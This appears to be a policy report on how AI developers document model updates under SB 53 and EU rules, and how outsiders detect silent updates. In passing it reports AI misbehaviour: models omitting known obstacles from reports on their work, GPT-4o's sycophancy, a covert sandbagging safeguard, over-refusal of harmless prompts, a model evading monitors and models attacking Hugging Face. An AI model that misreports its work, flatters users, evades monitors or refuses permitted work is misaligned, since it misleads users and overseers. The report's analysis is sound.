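Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the next version. Its announcement of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the two as "the same underlying model". The system card again has sections on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, harmful requests and agents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review published two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the card's update on alignment risk as a "delta", or change from the previous assessment. So a full card can rely on an earlier document,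 much as an addendum does.

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so the most natural reading of SB 53 is that they are one model and need at most one transparency report. The report would have to give the restrictions on both products, since the act requires it to include any that generally apply to the model's use. If Anthropic later gave Fable the safeguards of Mythos, users could do much more with it, but the weights wouldn't have changed. It's unclear under SB 53 whether that would count as modifying the model.

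In June, Anthropic revised a system card after a smaller change of this kind. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, described safeguards on using the model to develop frontier language models. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced those safeguards with one that switches to an Opus model. Anthropic's changelog lists the passages it rewrote, including one on the model's welfare, and a footnote it removed. This is a good way to document a change in safeguards because it corrects the description and lets readers see that it has changed.

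### What new tests found in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The risk ratings changed considerably for a point release. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Sol had been below that threshold in September. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

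The change to Sol stands out because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as an efficient model for "everyday work". Eight weeks after publishing the appendix on GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI could no longer rely on its conclusion about the model's hacking ability, and carrying over the September rating would have seriously understated the risk.

OpenAI also found that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. It adjusted how the models handle high-risk requests after they became easier to jailbreak. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Mowshowitz considers even the similar scores a bad sign, because more capable models need better alignment and are more likely to recognise when someone is testing them. The argument is plausible, but similar scores alone can't show that a model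 is hiding anything.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found another weakness before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes asking the model to help evade the checks that companies use to avoid selling dangerous DNA. With the separate biological classifiers turned off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

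| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio reports its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI provides updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

The updated version refused all the requests, even with the classifiers off. Ordinary users would have been fairly well protected anyway, because every version with full safeguards blocked these requests. But SecureBio points out that attackers may get around the classifiers, and that OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

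This is the strongest case in the sample for rerunning a test after an update. SecureBio found no clear jump in the model's biological capabilities, and a version without safeguards scored 69.8% on the DNA task, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. A developer that retested refusals only after capabilities improved might therefore have missed the problem.

The card also contains new tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights Bio-Probe, which measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results by seven academics. New tests like this can reveal abilities that older ones don't measure, but their results are hard to compare with an earlier model's unless the developer also tests that model.

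### Why developers publish shorter documents

The simplest reason for an addendum is that much of a new card would repeat the old one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety approach as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

Long cards also burden readers. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages. Mowshowitz, who reviews the major cards in detail, skips material that looks as expected and concentrates on what has changed. An addendum can make the changes easier to find, provided it lists every result it carries over and the reason each still applies.

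OpenAI's explanation for Luna comes closest to this standard because it lists the tests OpenAI skipped and the results that made them unnecessary. The phrase "largely the same" is much weaker because it describes the developer's methods, and the same methods can produce a model that behaves differently, as the refusal results for GPT-6.2 Astra show.

### Before and after SB 53 took effect

Developers appear to have published more after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In the sample, Anthropic went from an addendum for Opus 4.1 to full cards for Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI from an addendum for GPT-5.1 to a full card for GPT-6.2. OpenAI also documented an update that kept the models' names and a product that used an existing model.

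But the evidence that SB 53 caused this is weak. Anthropic had already published full cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in autumn 2025, and OpenAI still used addenda and appendices for several releases in 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro came out after the act took effect and had no card of its own. The law also cannot explain all of Anthropic's cards, because according to Kaplan, most of the company's 2026 models were below the compute threshold.

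Public cards may also have grown longer for other reasons. The models had become more dangerous, and GPT-6 Astra was the first that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave companies another reason to explain their safeguards. In August, the AI Office gained the power to fine developers, who may have found longer cards easier to write because they had prepared information for their Model Reports to the office.

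Publication dates don't show a clear change after SB 53 either. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing addenda on the day of release before SB 53. The only late card in the sample was Google's, from 2025, and the sample has no later Google release to compare it with.

### Whether a card is also the legal report

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to label a system card as its transparency report, even when the card serves as one. Anthropic comes fairly close to doing so in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In a section on its usage policy, it names the Frontier Compliance Framework as the document it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and identifies its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area.

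In that section, Anthropic writes only that the framework covers "models that fall under applicable regulatory regimes". It doesn't say that the card is the transparency report or that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a reader can't tell from the section whether California required the card or Anthropic published it voluntarily.

The card contains most of what the act would require. It links to Anthropic's support page, describes the model as multilingual with text-only output, and summarises the risk assessments and the work of outside testers such as METR. If Fable 5.1 is a frontier model, Anthropic could probably use the card as its report without much extra work.

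OpenAI's appendix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna is harder to assess. It is part of the Astra card, so OpenAI could present the card and appendix together as the "larger document" that SB 53 allows. This would work for the test results and test descriptions, but less well for the safeguards, which OpenAI describes in the separate GPT-5.6 card. If Sol and Luna are frontier models and OpenAI's framework required those safeguards, it would be safer to summarise them in the appendix.

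With a clear label, readers and regulators would know which documents the developer was relying on to meet its legal duty and could check them against the act's list of required contents.

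## Silent updates and how outsiders detect them

A silent update is a change to a deployed model or product that the developer doesn't announce at the time. It has no system card or addendum, so users often notice the change before the developer explains it.

| What changed | Kind of change | When users had it | When the company explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Post-training | 24 to 29 April 2025 | Briefly on 29 April, in full on 2 May |
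| Grok's replies on X | System prompt | From 14 May 2025 | Within two days |
| Several Claude models | Faults in the servers | August and September 2025 | September 2025 |
| Claude Code | Default setting, software bug, system prompt | 4 March to 20 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hidden safeguard | From 9 June 2026 | In the system card on release day |

### GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

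OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a round of post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

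OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update. Two days after completing the rollout, it rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model.

OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. It published a first explanation on 29 April, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, recalls finding that explanation "relatively thin" and welcomes the longer one of 2 May, in which OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's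 models and list their known limitations. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

Changing a system prompt can have an equally visible effect without any training. Early on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt for Grok's replies on X, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person had got around xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

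In July, xAI had to reverse further prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses, according to The Decoder (2025). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) counts three such incidents that year, starting in February. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Claude in 2025 and 2026

In August and September 2025, Claude gave worse answers because of faults in Anthropic's servers, although Anthropic had not changed the models. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

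- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A misconfigured group of servers corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days, and from Sonnet 4 for just over a week.
- A compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause.

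Much the same happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights and the API were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- **Less reasoning by default.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the interface seem frozen. Users found Claude Code less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
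- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software repeat this on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- **Shorter answers.** On 16 April, Anthropic added word limits to the system prompt. It removed them four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance.

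Anthropic had told users about the first change in a message inside the product, so only the other two were silent. It began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems, partly because two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible. It published its full account 50 days after the first change.

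### Safeguards that affect only some requests

A safeguard can weaken a model's answers to a few requests without changing the rest. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model openly switched to a less powerful one for restricted requests about biology and cybersecurity. However, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5, without telling the user, gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about developing frontier AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

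Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the system card, so it wasn't strictly silent, but someone who received a weakened answer couldn't tell. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the decision but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restrictions.

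As a safeguard, OpenAI may reroute GPT-5.3-Codex requests to the older GPT-5.2 if its detection systems mistake them for suspicious cyber activity, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. In February 2026, a user on the forum Hacker News noticed the older model's name in a response log and asked about it in *Ask HN*. By the end of April, Codex showed users a notice when their requests were rerouted, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026).

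Some suspected updates never get an explanation. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, collects complaints that Google tightened the filters in its Gemini app in late August. One user reported that the app treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. In the release notes, Google mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Google doesn't appear to have confirmed a change, and the complaints alone aren't enough to establish whether it altered the filters, the model or neither.

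### Comparing answers over time

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a closed model, but they can send it the same requests at different times and compare the answers. But an unchanged model's answers also vary, because most services choose each word partly at random. Even without that randomness, the result depends slightly on which other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. A tester therefore has to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

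The table compares four methods, using figures from the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues and a 2026 follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues. The researchers made slightly altered copies of small open-weight models, for example by fine-tuning them or adding noise to the weights, and tested how well each method distinguished the copies from the originals. AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

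| Method | What the tester sends | Sign of a change | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Different accuracy on individual questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Samples of longer answers | 25 prompts, with answers of 50 tokens | Different distribution of answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Samples of first words | 5 very short prompts, 3 times each | Different mix of first words | 0.90 | $2.20 |
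| Token probabilities | The letter "x" | Different average probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The costs are for hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The third row comes from the follow-up, which used nine models instead of five, and its cost covers a complete test every hour. The other costs cover sending each prompt once an hour, which is only one of the ten rounds a test needs. The comparison is therefore rough, but the costs differ by more than these differences in method can explain.

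Outsiders can look for silent updates by running the same benchmarks repeatedly. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks and reported large changes, some for the worse. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were publicly known to be different, so the study didn't uncover a silent update. Critics also objected that the study treated changes in behaviour as losses of capability. For example, if a model starts adding formatting marks around its code, its answers may fail an automatic check even though the code works as well as before.

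Benchmarks can show whether a change matters for a particular task, but running them often is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The cheaper method of sampling a model's output uses temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness. The model then normally starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. But for some prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, two or more words are almost equally likely to come first, and the first word varies. Even a tiny change to the model's weights can break this near-tie, after which the model starts with only one of the words.

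To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers don't all start with the same word. The tester then collects 50 answers to each as a reference. In the simplest version of the test, the tester concludes that the model has changed if a word appears in the reference answers but not in the new ones, or the reverse.

Suppose two words are equally likely, and the tester has *n* reference answers and *m* new ones. The probability of a false alarm is then at most:

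2 × (1/2)^*n* + 2 × (1/2)^*m*

Suppose a model is equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. With 50 reference answers and three new ones, the test gives a false alarm about 25% of the time, because three new answers from an unchanged model will all start with the same word one time in four. The test is much less likely to miss a real change, because if the model now uses only one of the words, the tester will miss the change only if all 50 reference answers happened to start with that word.

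Using five prompts makes false alarms much rarer. If the prompts' results are independent, all five would appear to have lost a word by chance only about once in a thousand tests. The researchers therefore average the differences across prompts and set a threshold for the average.

In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 model services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The changelog of Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, confirmed that one of these changes came from redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method doesn't work everywhere, since the researchers found no border inputs for about a fifth of the 131 services they examined.

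Resellers can also secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one customers pay for. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this by repeatedly asking the model to make simple choices, such as picking a number, a letter or a colour from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the researchers compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. Each audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

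The same test could compare a service's current answers with its past ones. But the researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5%, so someone who ran the test every day would expect about 18 false alarms a year. A changed setting can also produce a positive result when the model is the same.

**Token probabilities.** Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely words along with the answer. These contain more information than the answer alone, because a probability can shift without changing which word the model chooses. In the 2025 method, the tester sends "x", asks for one token and records the logarithms of the probabilities. After ten requests to each version, the tester calculates:

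*S* = the average, across tokens, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The tester then repeatedly shuffles the 20 results, splits them into two groups of ten and recalculates *S*. If few of these random splits give a value as large as the original, the model or its servers have probably changed. This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They had no independent record of what had changed, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

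The main drawback is that only 23% of the services reachable through the gateway OpenRouter returned probabilities. Companies can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring a limit of at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter. That could raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap.

### What these tests miss

The cheapest tests work best when a change affects every answer, as further post-training usually does. They would probably have missed most of the Claude problems. The Claude Code changes didn't affect the API, and the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so sending "x" to the API would have revealed neither. It also wouldn't have triggered Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which applied only to requests about AI development.

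Faults that affect only some requests are easier but still difficult to find. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server, a test with 15 requests will reach it two or three times on average. That is probably too few to move the result past the threshold, but a tester who sent several hundred requests would have a much better chance of detecting the fault.

A positive result also doesn't show what caused the change or whether it matters, so it makes sense to use a cheap test to decide when to run a more expensive benchmark. Most app users can't easily run either, because both need an interface that software can call repeatedly.

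### What developers offer instead

Release notes can describe changes that outsiders would struggle to identify, but the developer decides what to include. Since its 2025 promise, OpenAI has published a detailed document for the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but its changelog entries for the chat-latest alias don't list what changed. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic said it would explain product decisions on a new X account and in GitHub discussions. This should help with deliberate changes, but not with bugs the developer hasn't noticed.

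Fixed snapshots give API customers more protection. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored, which included a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. Of the 37 changes they suspected, 34 affected open-weight models. Customers who use such a model through a hosting company depend on that company to run the same version in the same way. Snapshots don't protect customers from server faults like those that affected Claude in 2025.

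Published system prompts let outsiders compare the wording before and after a change. They would be most useful for a case like Grok's in May 2025, if the published copy matches the prompt in use and the company updates it promptly. But they don't show changes to the weights, the filters or the software around the model, and publishing them didn't prevent Grok's problems in July.

Companies also report faults on status pages. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of the API, but the first notice didn't give the cause or describe how the answers had changed. The status page's availability figures combine all models and types of error, so a problem with one model may hardly affect them.

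Companies use retirement notices to tell customers when a model will stop being available, which gives them time to test a replacement. But the old name may keep working after the model is retired. After Together AI redirected its Mistral model, software that used the old name could continue to run and receive answers from the new model, and customers who hadn't read the changelog might not have known. The field that exposed OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests would help customers detect such a change, as long as the company fills it in with the name of the model that actually answered.

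## Which changes fall outside every trigger

Almost any change to a leading model could create a duty under some rule, but very few changes clearly require the developer to publish anything about safety. The table applies the rules to twelve changes. Unless a row gives different facts, the developer is large, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and is updating its own model, which took more than 10^26 operations to train and is available in both California and the EU.

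In the EU column, "yes" includes documents the developer keeps on file or sends only to the AI Office. In the voluntary column, "depends" means the developer decides case by case.

| Change | SB 53 | AB 2013 | One-third rule | EU rules for own models | Voluntary practice | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest post-training update | Depends | Depends | No | Yes | Depends | Whether the developer considers the change substantial |
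| New system prompt | No | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | Whether the prompt materially changes risk or functionality |
| Loosened safeguard | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | Whether the safeguard is in the weights, and how much risk rises |
| New tools or agent software | No | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | How much more the model can do with them |
| More computation per answer | No | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | How much better the answers get |
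| Distilled model | Depends | Yes | No | Yes | Depends | Whether the larger model's compute counts |
| Update to a model under 10^26 | No | Depends | No | Yes | Depends | Whether the new total stays under the threshold |
| Third party's fine-tune below one third | Depends | Depends | No | No | Depends | Whether the first developer's compute counts |
| Small updates that add up to a large one | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | Which earlier version the developer compares with |
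| Internal use only | No | No | No | Depends | Depends | Whether the version belongs to a model already on the market |
| Preview for selected testers | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | Whether the testers are mainly evaluators or customers |
| Server fault that worsens answers | No | No | No | No | Depends | The developer hasn't changed the model |

SB 53 doesn't settle whether new software around a model modifies the model. The table assumes that such software does not modify it. This narrow reading fits the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which identifies frontier models by their training compute and describes weights as the parameters that training adjusts. On a broader reading, the table's three rows for prompts, tools and computation would change from "no" to "depends".

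Even then, the SB 53 column would contain no "yes". Only the server fault gets a "no" under all four legal rules, but this is partly because the table assumes a very capable model and a developer that has signed the Code. If the model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, the developer would normally have no Model Report to update. The main rule for a new prompt, tool or filter would then be AB 2013, which requires a document that covers only data.

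### Changes that no rule reaches

Developers can often improve a model's answers by training it further or letting it reason for longer. Suppose two companies each raise their model's score on a hacking test from 20% to 45%, one by using 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and the other by allowing ten times as many reasoning tokens. Attackers gain about as much from either change. But in California, only the company that trained its model has clearly modified it and has to decide whether the modification is substantial. The Code of Practice treats the two companies alike, because it lists more computation per answer among the changes that can require an updated Model Report.

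SB 53 can apply to a change that doesn't alter a model's weights if the developer's own framework covers that change. In its framework, Meta has promised a public report when new tools materially increase a model's dangerous capabilities, and the act penalises a large developer that breaks its framework. The Attorney General could therefore enforce Meta's promise even if a court decided that a new tool doesn't modify a model, but no one could bring the same case against a company that had never made the promise.

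The most serious gap concerns people who alter someone else's model. A person who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards with far less than a third of the original compute. AB 2013 applies only if the person offers the altered model to the public, so someone who keeps it or shares it with a few friends probably doesn't have to produce a document under any of these rules.

A new documentation duty would do little to stop someone who intends harm, since that person wouldn't comply. It would help more with companies that make a model dangerous by accident, for example by improving a legitimate skill that also helps attackers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* discusses requiring such companies to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and to report incidents. But a company often can't assess its own modification properly without information about the underlying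 model, and the original developer can't predict every modification.

The paper recommends that governments start with voluntary guidance and rules for original developers, then add targeted duties for modifiers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense because there are many modifiers and some are individuals. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance with the EU AI Act. That figure covers much more than documenting one change, but even a small part of it would be too much for someone fine-tuning a model at home.

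Server faults are a weaker case for a new trigger because a developer can't document a fault before it knows about it. A duty to explain serious faults afterwards, as Anthropic did voluntarily in 2025 and 2026, would fit better than a rule on updates.

### Changes that the developer judges

Whether a modest update calls for a new report can depend on which earlier version the developer compares it with. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of simulated attacks, and each of five updates adds five percentage points. The developer's framework calls for a new report when the score rises by more than ten points.

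| Version | Score | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version in the last report | 20% | – | – |
| First update | 25% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second update | 30% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Third update | 35% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Fourth update | 40% | 5 points | 20 points if there is still no new report |
| Fifth update | 45% | 5 points | 25 points if there is still no new report |

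If the developer compares each update with the previous version, it never has to report, even though the score more than doubles. If it compares each update with the last reported version, it must report at the third update. The text of SB 53 appears to permit either method. The Code of Practice would require the developer to consider the updates' combined effect.

The status of a preview is also arguable, because a company can describe the same twenty users as evaluators or as early customers. Developers can still choose to document a model at this stage, as OpenAI did when it published a system card for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, a month before it released the full model.

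That card is part of a dispute over how far outsiders can check a developer's judgement. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to give it a tier from one to three for each risk. The Midas Project found no tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

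OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had rated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and it says the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This response answers part of the complaint, since the two policies overlap on cyber and biological risks, but it is less convincing on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess.

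The Midas Project could make this complaint because the promise was specific, and anyone can check whether a system card includes the four tiers. OpenAI has made no comparably specific promise about when an updated model needs a California report, so a watchdog that suspected one was missing would have nothing to check against. Under SB 53, a developer can also discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out.

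### Documents that the public cannot see

The Code of Practice covers more of the twelve changes than any American law does, but most of the documents produced under it are confidential. The AI Office might receive a full assessment of a new computer-control tool while customers learn only that the tool exists. A confidential document is still much better than none, because the AI Office can act on it. But outside researchers can't check the developer's reasoning, and a hospital or bank that uses the model can't take the results into account.

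SB 53 also places some requirements on internal use, despite the "no" in the table. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a frontier model "extensively" internally. If the developer skips a review that its framework requires, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The public still gets no report on the version in use, and the summaries that the developer sends to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential.

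Some of this secrecy is justified. California's lawmakers found that the internal assessments could contain information that threatens public safety. For example, a detailed account of how an experimental model evaded its monitors could help someone else's model do the same. Companies may also write more candidly when competitors and plaintiffs won't read the assessments.

But the act requires some information from other sensitive documents to be published. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. The act requires nothing similar for the summaries of risk from internal use, so the public will get no information about how developers rate the risks of models they haven't released.

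### The GPT-4o update under today's rules

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. If OpenAI released the same update now, it would probably not have to publish a warning to users about the flattery.

SB 53 would apply only if GPT-4o's training had taken more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many it took. Even if the training had passed that threshold, OpenAI would probably have concluded that the change wasn't substantial, because it expected the change to be subtle. If a court disagreed, the act would have required a report, but the report wouldn't have had to mention flattery, which isn't among the catastrophic risks the act covers.

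AB 2013 has a better chance of applying. The update changed how the model behaved, and OpenAI had used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the change in performance was material, OpenAI would have had to make sure its public summary covered those ratings, including whether they contained personal information. A careful reader might then have learned that OpenAI was training the model to please people. But a summary that already mentioned user feedback might have needed no change.

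In the EU, OpenAI would have until August 2027 to comply for GPT-4o, because the model was on the market before August 2025. For a newer model, OpenAI would have to revise the technical documentation. It might also have to update the Model Report, since sycophancy is a behavioural tendency and signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation. But OpenAI's tests had looked good, so it might not have had reasonable grounds to update the report until users complained. By the time it finished a new assessment, it would already have restored the old version.

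After the incident, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT. Such an announcement would have helped more, because users could have connected the model's odd behaviour with a change made that week. It still wouldn't have mentioned sycophancy, since OpenAI had no test for it. A stricter trigger can make a developer write a document sooner, but the developer can't report a result it never measured.

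### The Carnegie report and OpenAI's request

Two recent contributions to the debate over SB 53 barely discuss the update trigger. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) in November as a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. The title refers to letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims about those practices.

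The report's summary calls for better evaluation of models, enough information for the government about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research, but it doesn't list model updates among these priorities. It does say that the level of detail in companies' frameworks is an early choice that will shape how California manages risk for years. This choice directly affects updates because a large developer must use its framework to explain its test for a substantial modification. If California accepts frameworks without such a test, it will have little to verify.

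OpenAI made its request on 21 August, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes it as the first call by a major AI lab to change the act. OpenAI wants three things:

- SB 53 should cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation.
- Developers should have to monitor those models for potentially serious incidents.
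- Developers should have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wants the rules to go beyond reporting. None of the three changes would affect when a developer must report on an updated model. They would partly cover internal use, since a developer would have to monitor a modified version before release. But OpenAI defines the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. A version much better at designing pathogens wouldn't meet that definition unless it also breached a third party's security.

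In September, OpenAI supported four more California bills. They concerned independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. California has since adopted laws that set standards for independent audits and assessments, as CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Good auditors could help with updates if they reviewed developers' decisions not to report, but they would still need a clear test for judging those decisions.

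### How five proposals would handle known changes

Lawmakers could make the triggers stricter in several ways. The table applies five of them to the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's dots, and GPT-6.2 Sol. Dots are agents that run continuously on the existing GPT-6 Astra model. GPT-6.2 Sol reached the Critical level for cybersecurity eight weeks after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol below that level. OpenAI published test results for dots and GPT-6.2 anyway, so for those two the question is whether the stricter triggers would have required it to.

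| Proposal | GPT-4o update | Dots | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report after a measured change in capability | No | Only if the tests cover the whole product | Yes |
| Report after a set amount of further training | Probably not | No | Unknown, because the compute is undisclosed |
| Report every three months | Yes, but probably after the rollback | Yes, perhaps months late | Yes, perhaps months late |
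| Public change log | Yes, but without the flattery | Yes | Yes, but perhaps without the new rating |
| Legal definition modelled on AB 2013 | Arguably | Probably | Yes |

### A measured change in capability

A capability trigger would require a report whenever a model's score on an agreed set of tests rose by more than a fixed margin. It is the most direct of the proposals because it measures what the public cares about, however the developer achieved it. It would cover gains from new tools and longer reasoning as well as from training, if the developer tested the model with the tools and settings customers would get.

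The main burden of requiring full documentation for every update is the testing. OpenAI published documents for six releases or updates in the eight weeks from 22 September to 17 November 2026. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as enough for most evaluations. If all six had needed a full set of evaluations, OpenAI would have had to fit 24 weeks of testing into eight, running three full evaluations at a time. It could hire more people or release updates more slowly. A smaller company might have to hold back improvements, including ones that made its model safer.

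Developers could reduce this burden by running a short screening test on every update and a full evaluation only when scores rise by a large enough margin. That margin has to allow for chance. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged model will trigger at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A wider margin would prevent most of these false alarms but miss smaller improvements. Comparing each version with the last reported one would at least stop those improvements from accumulating unnoticed.

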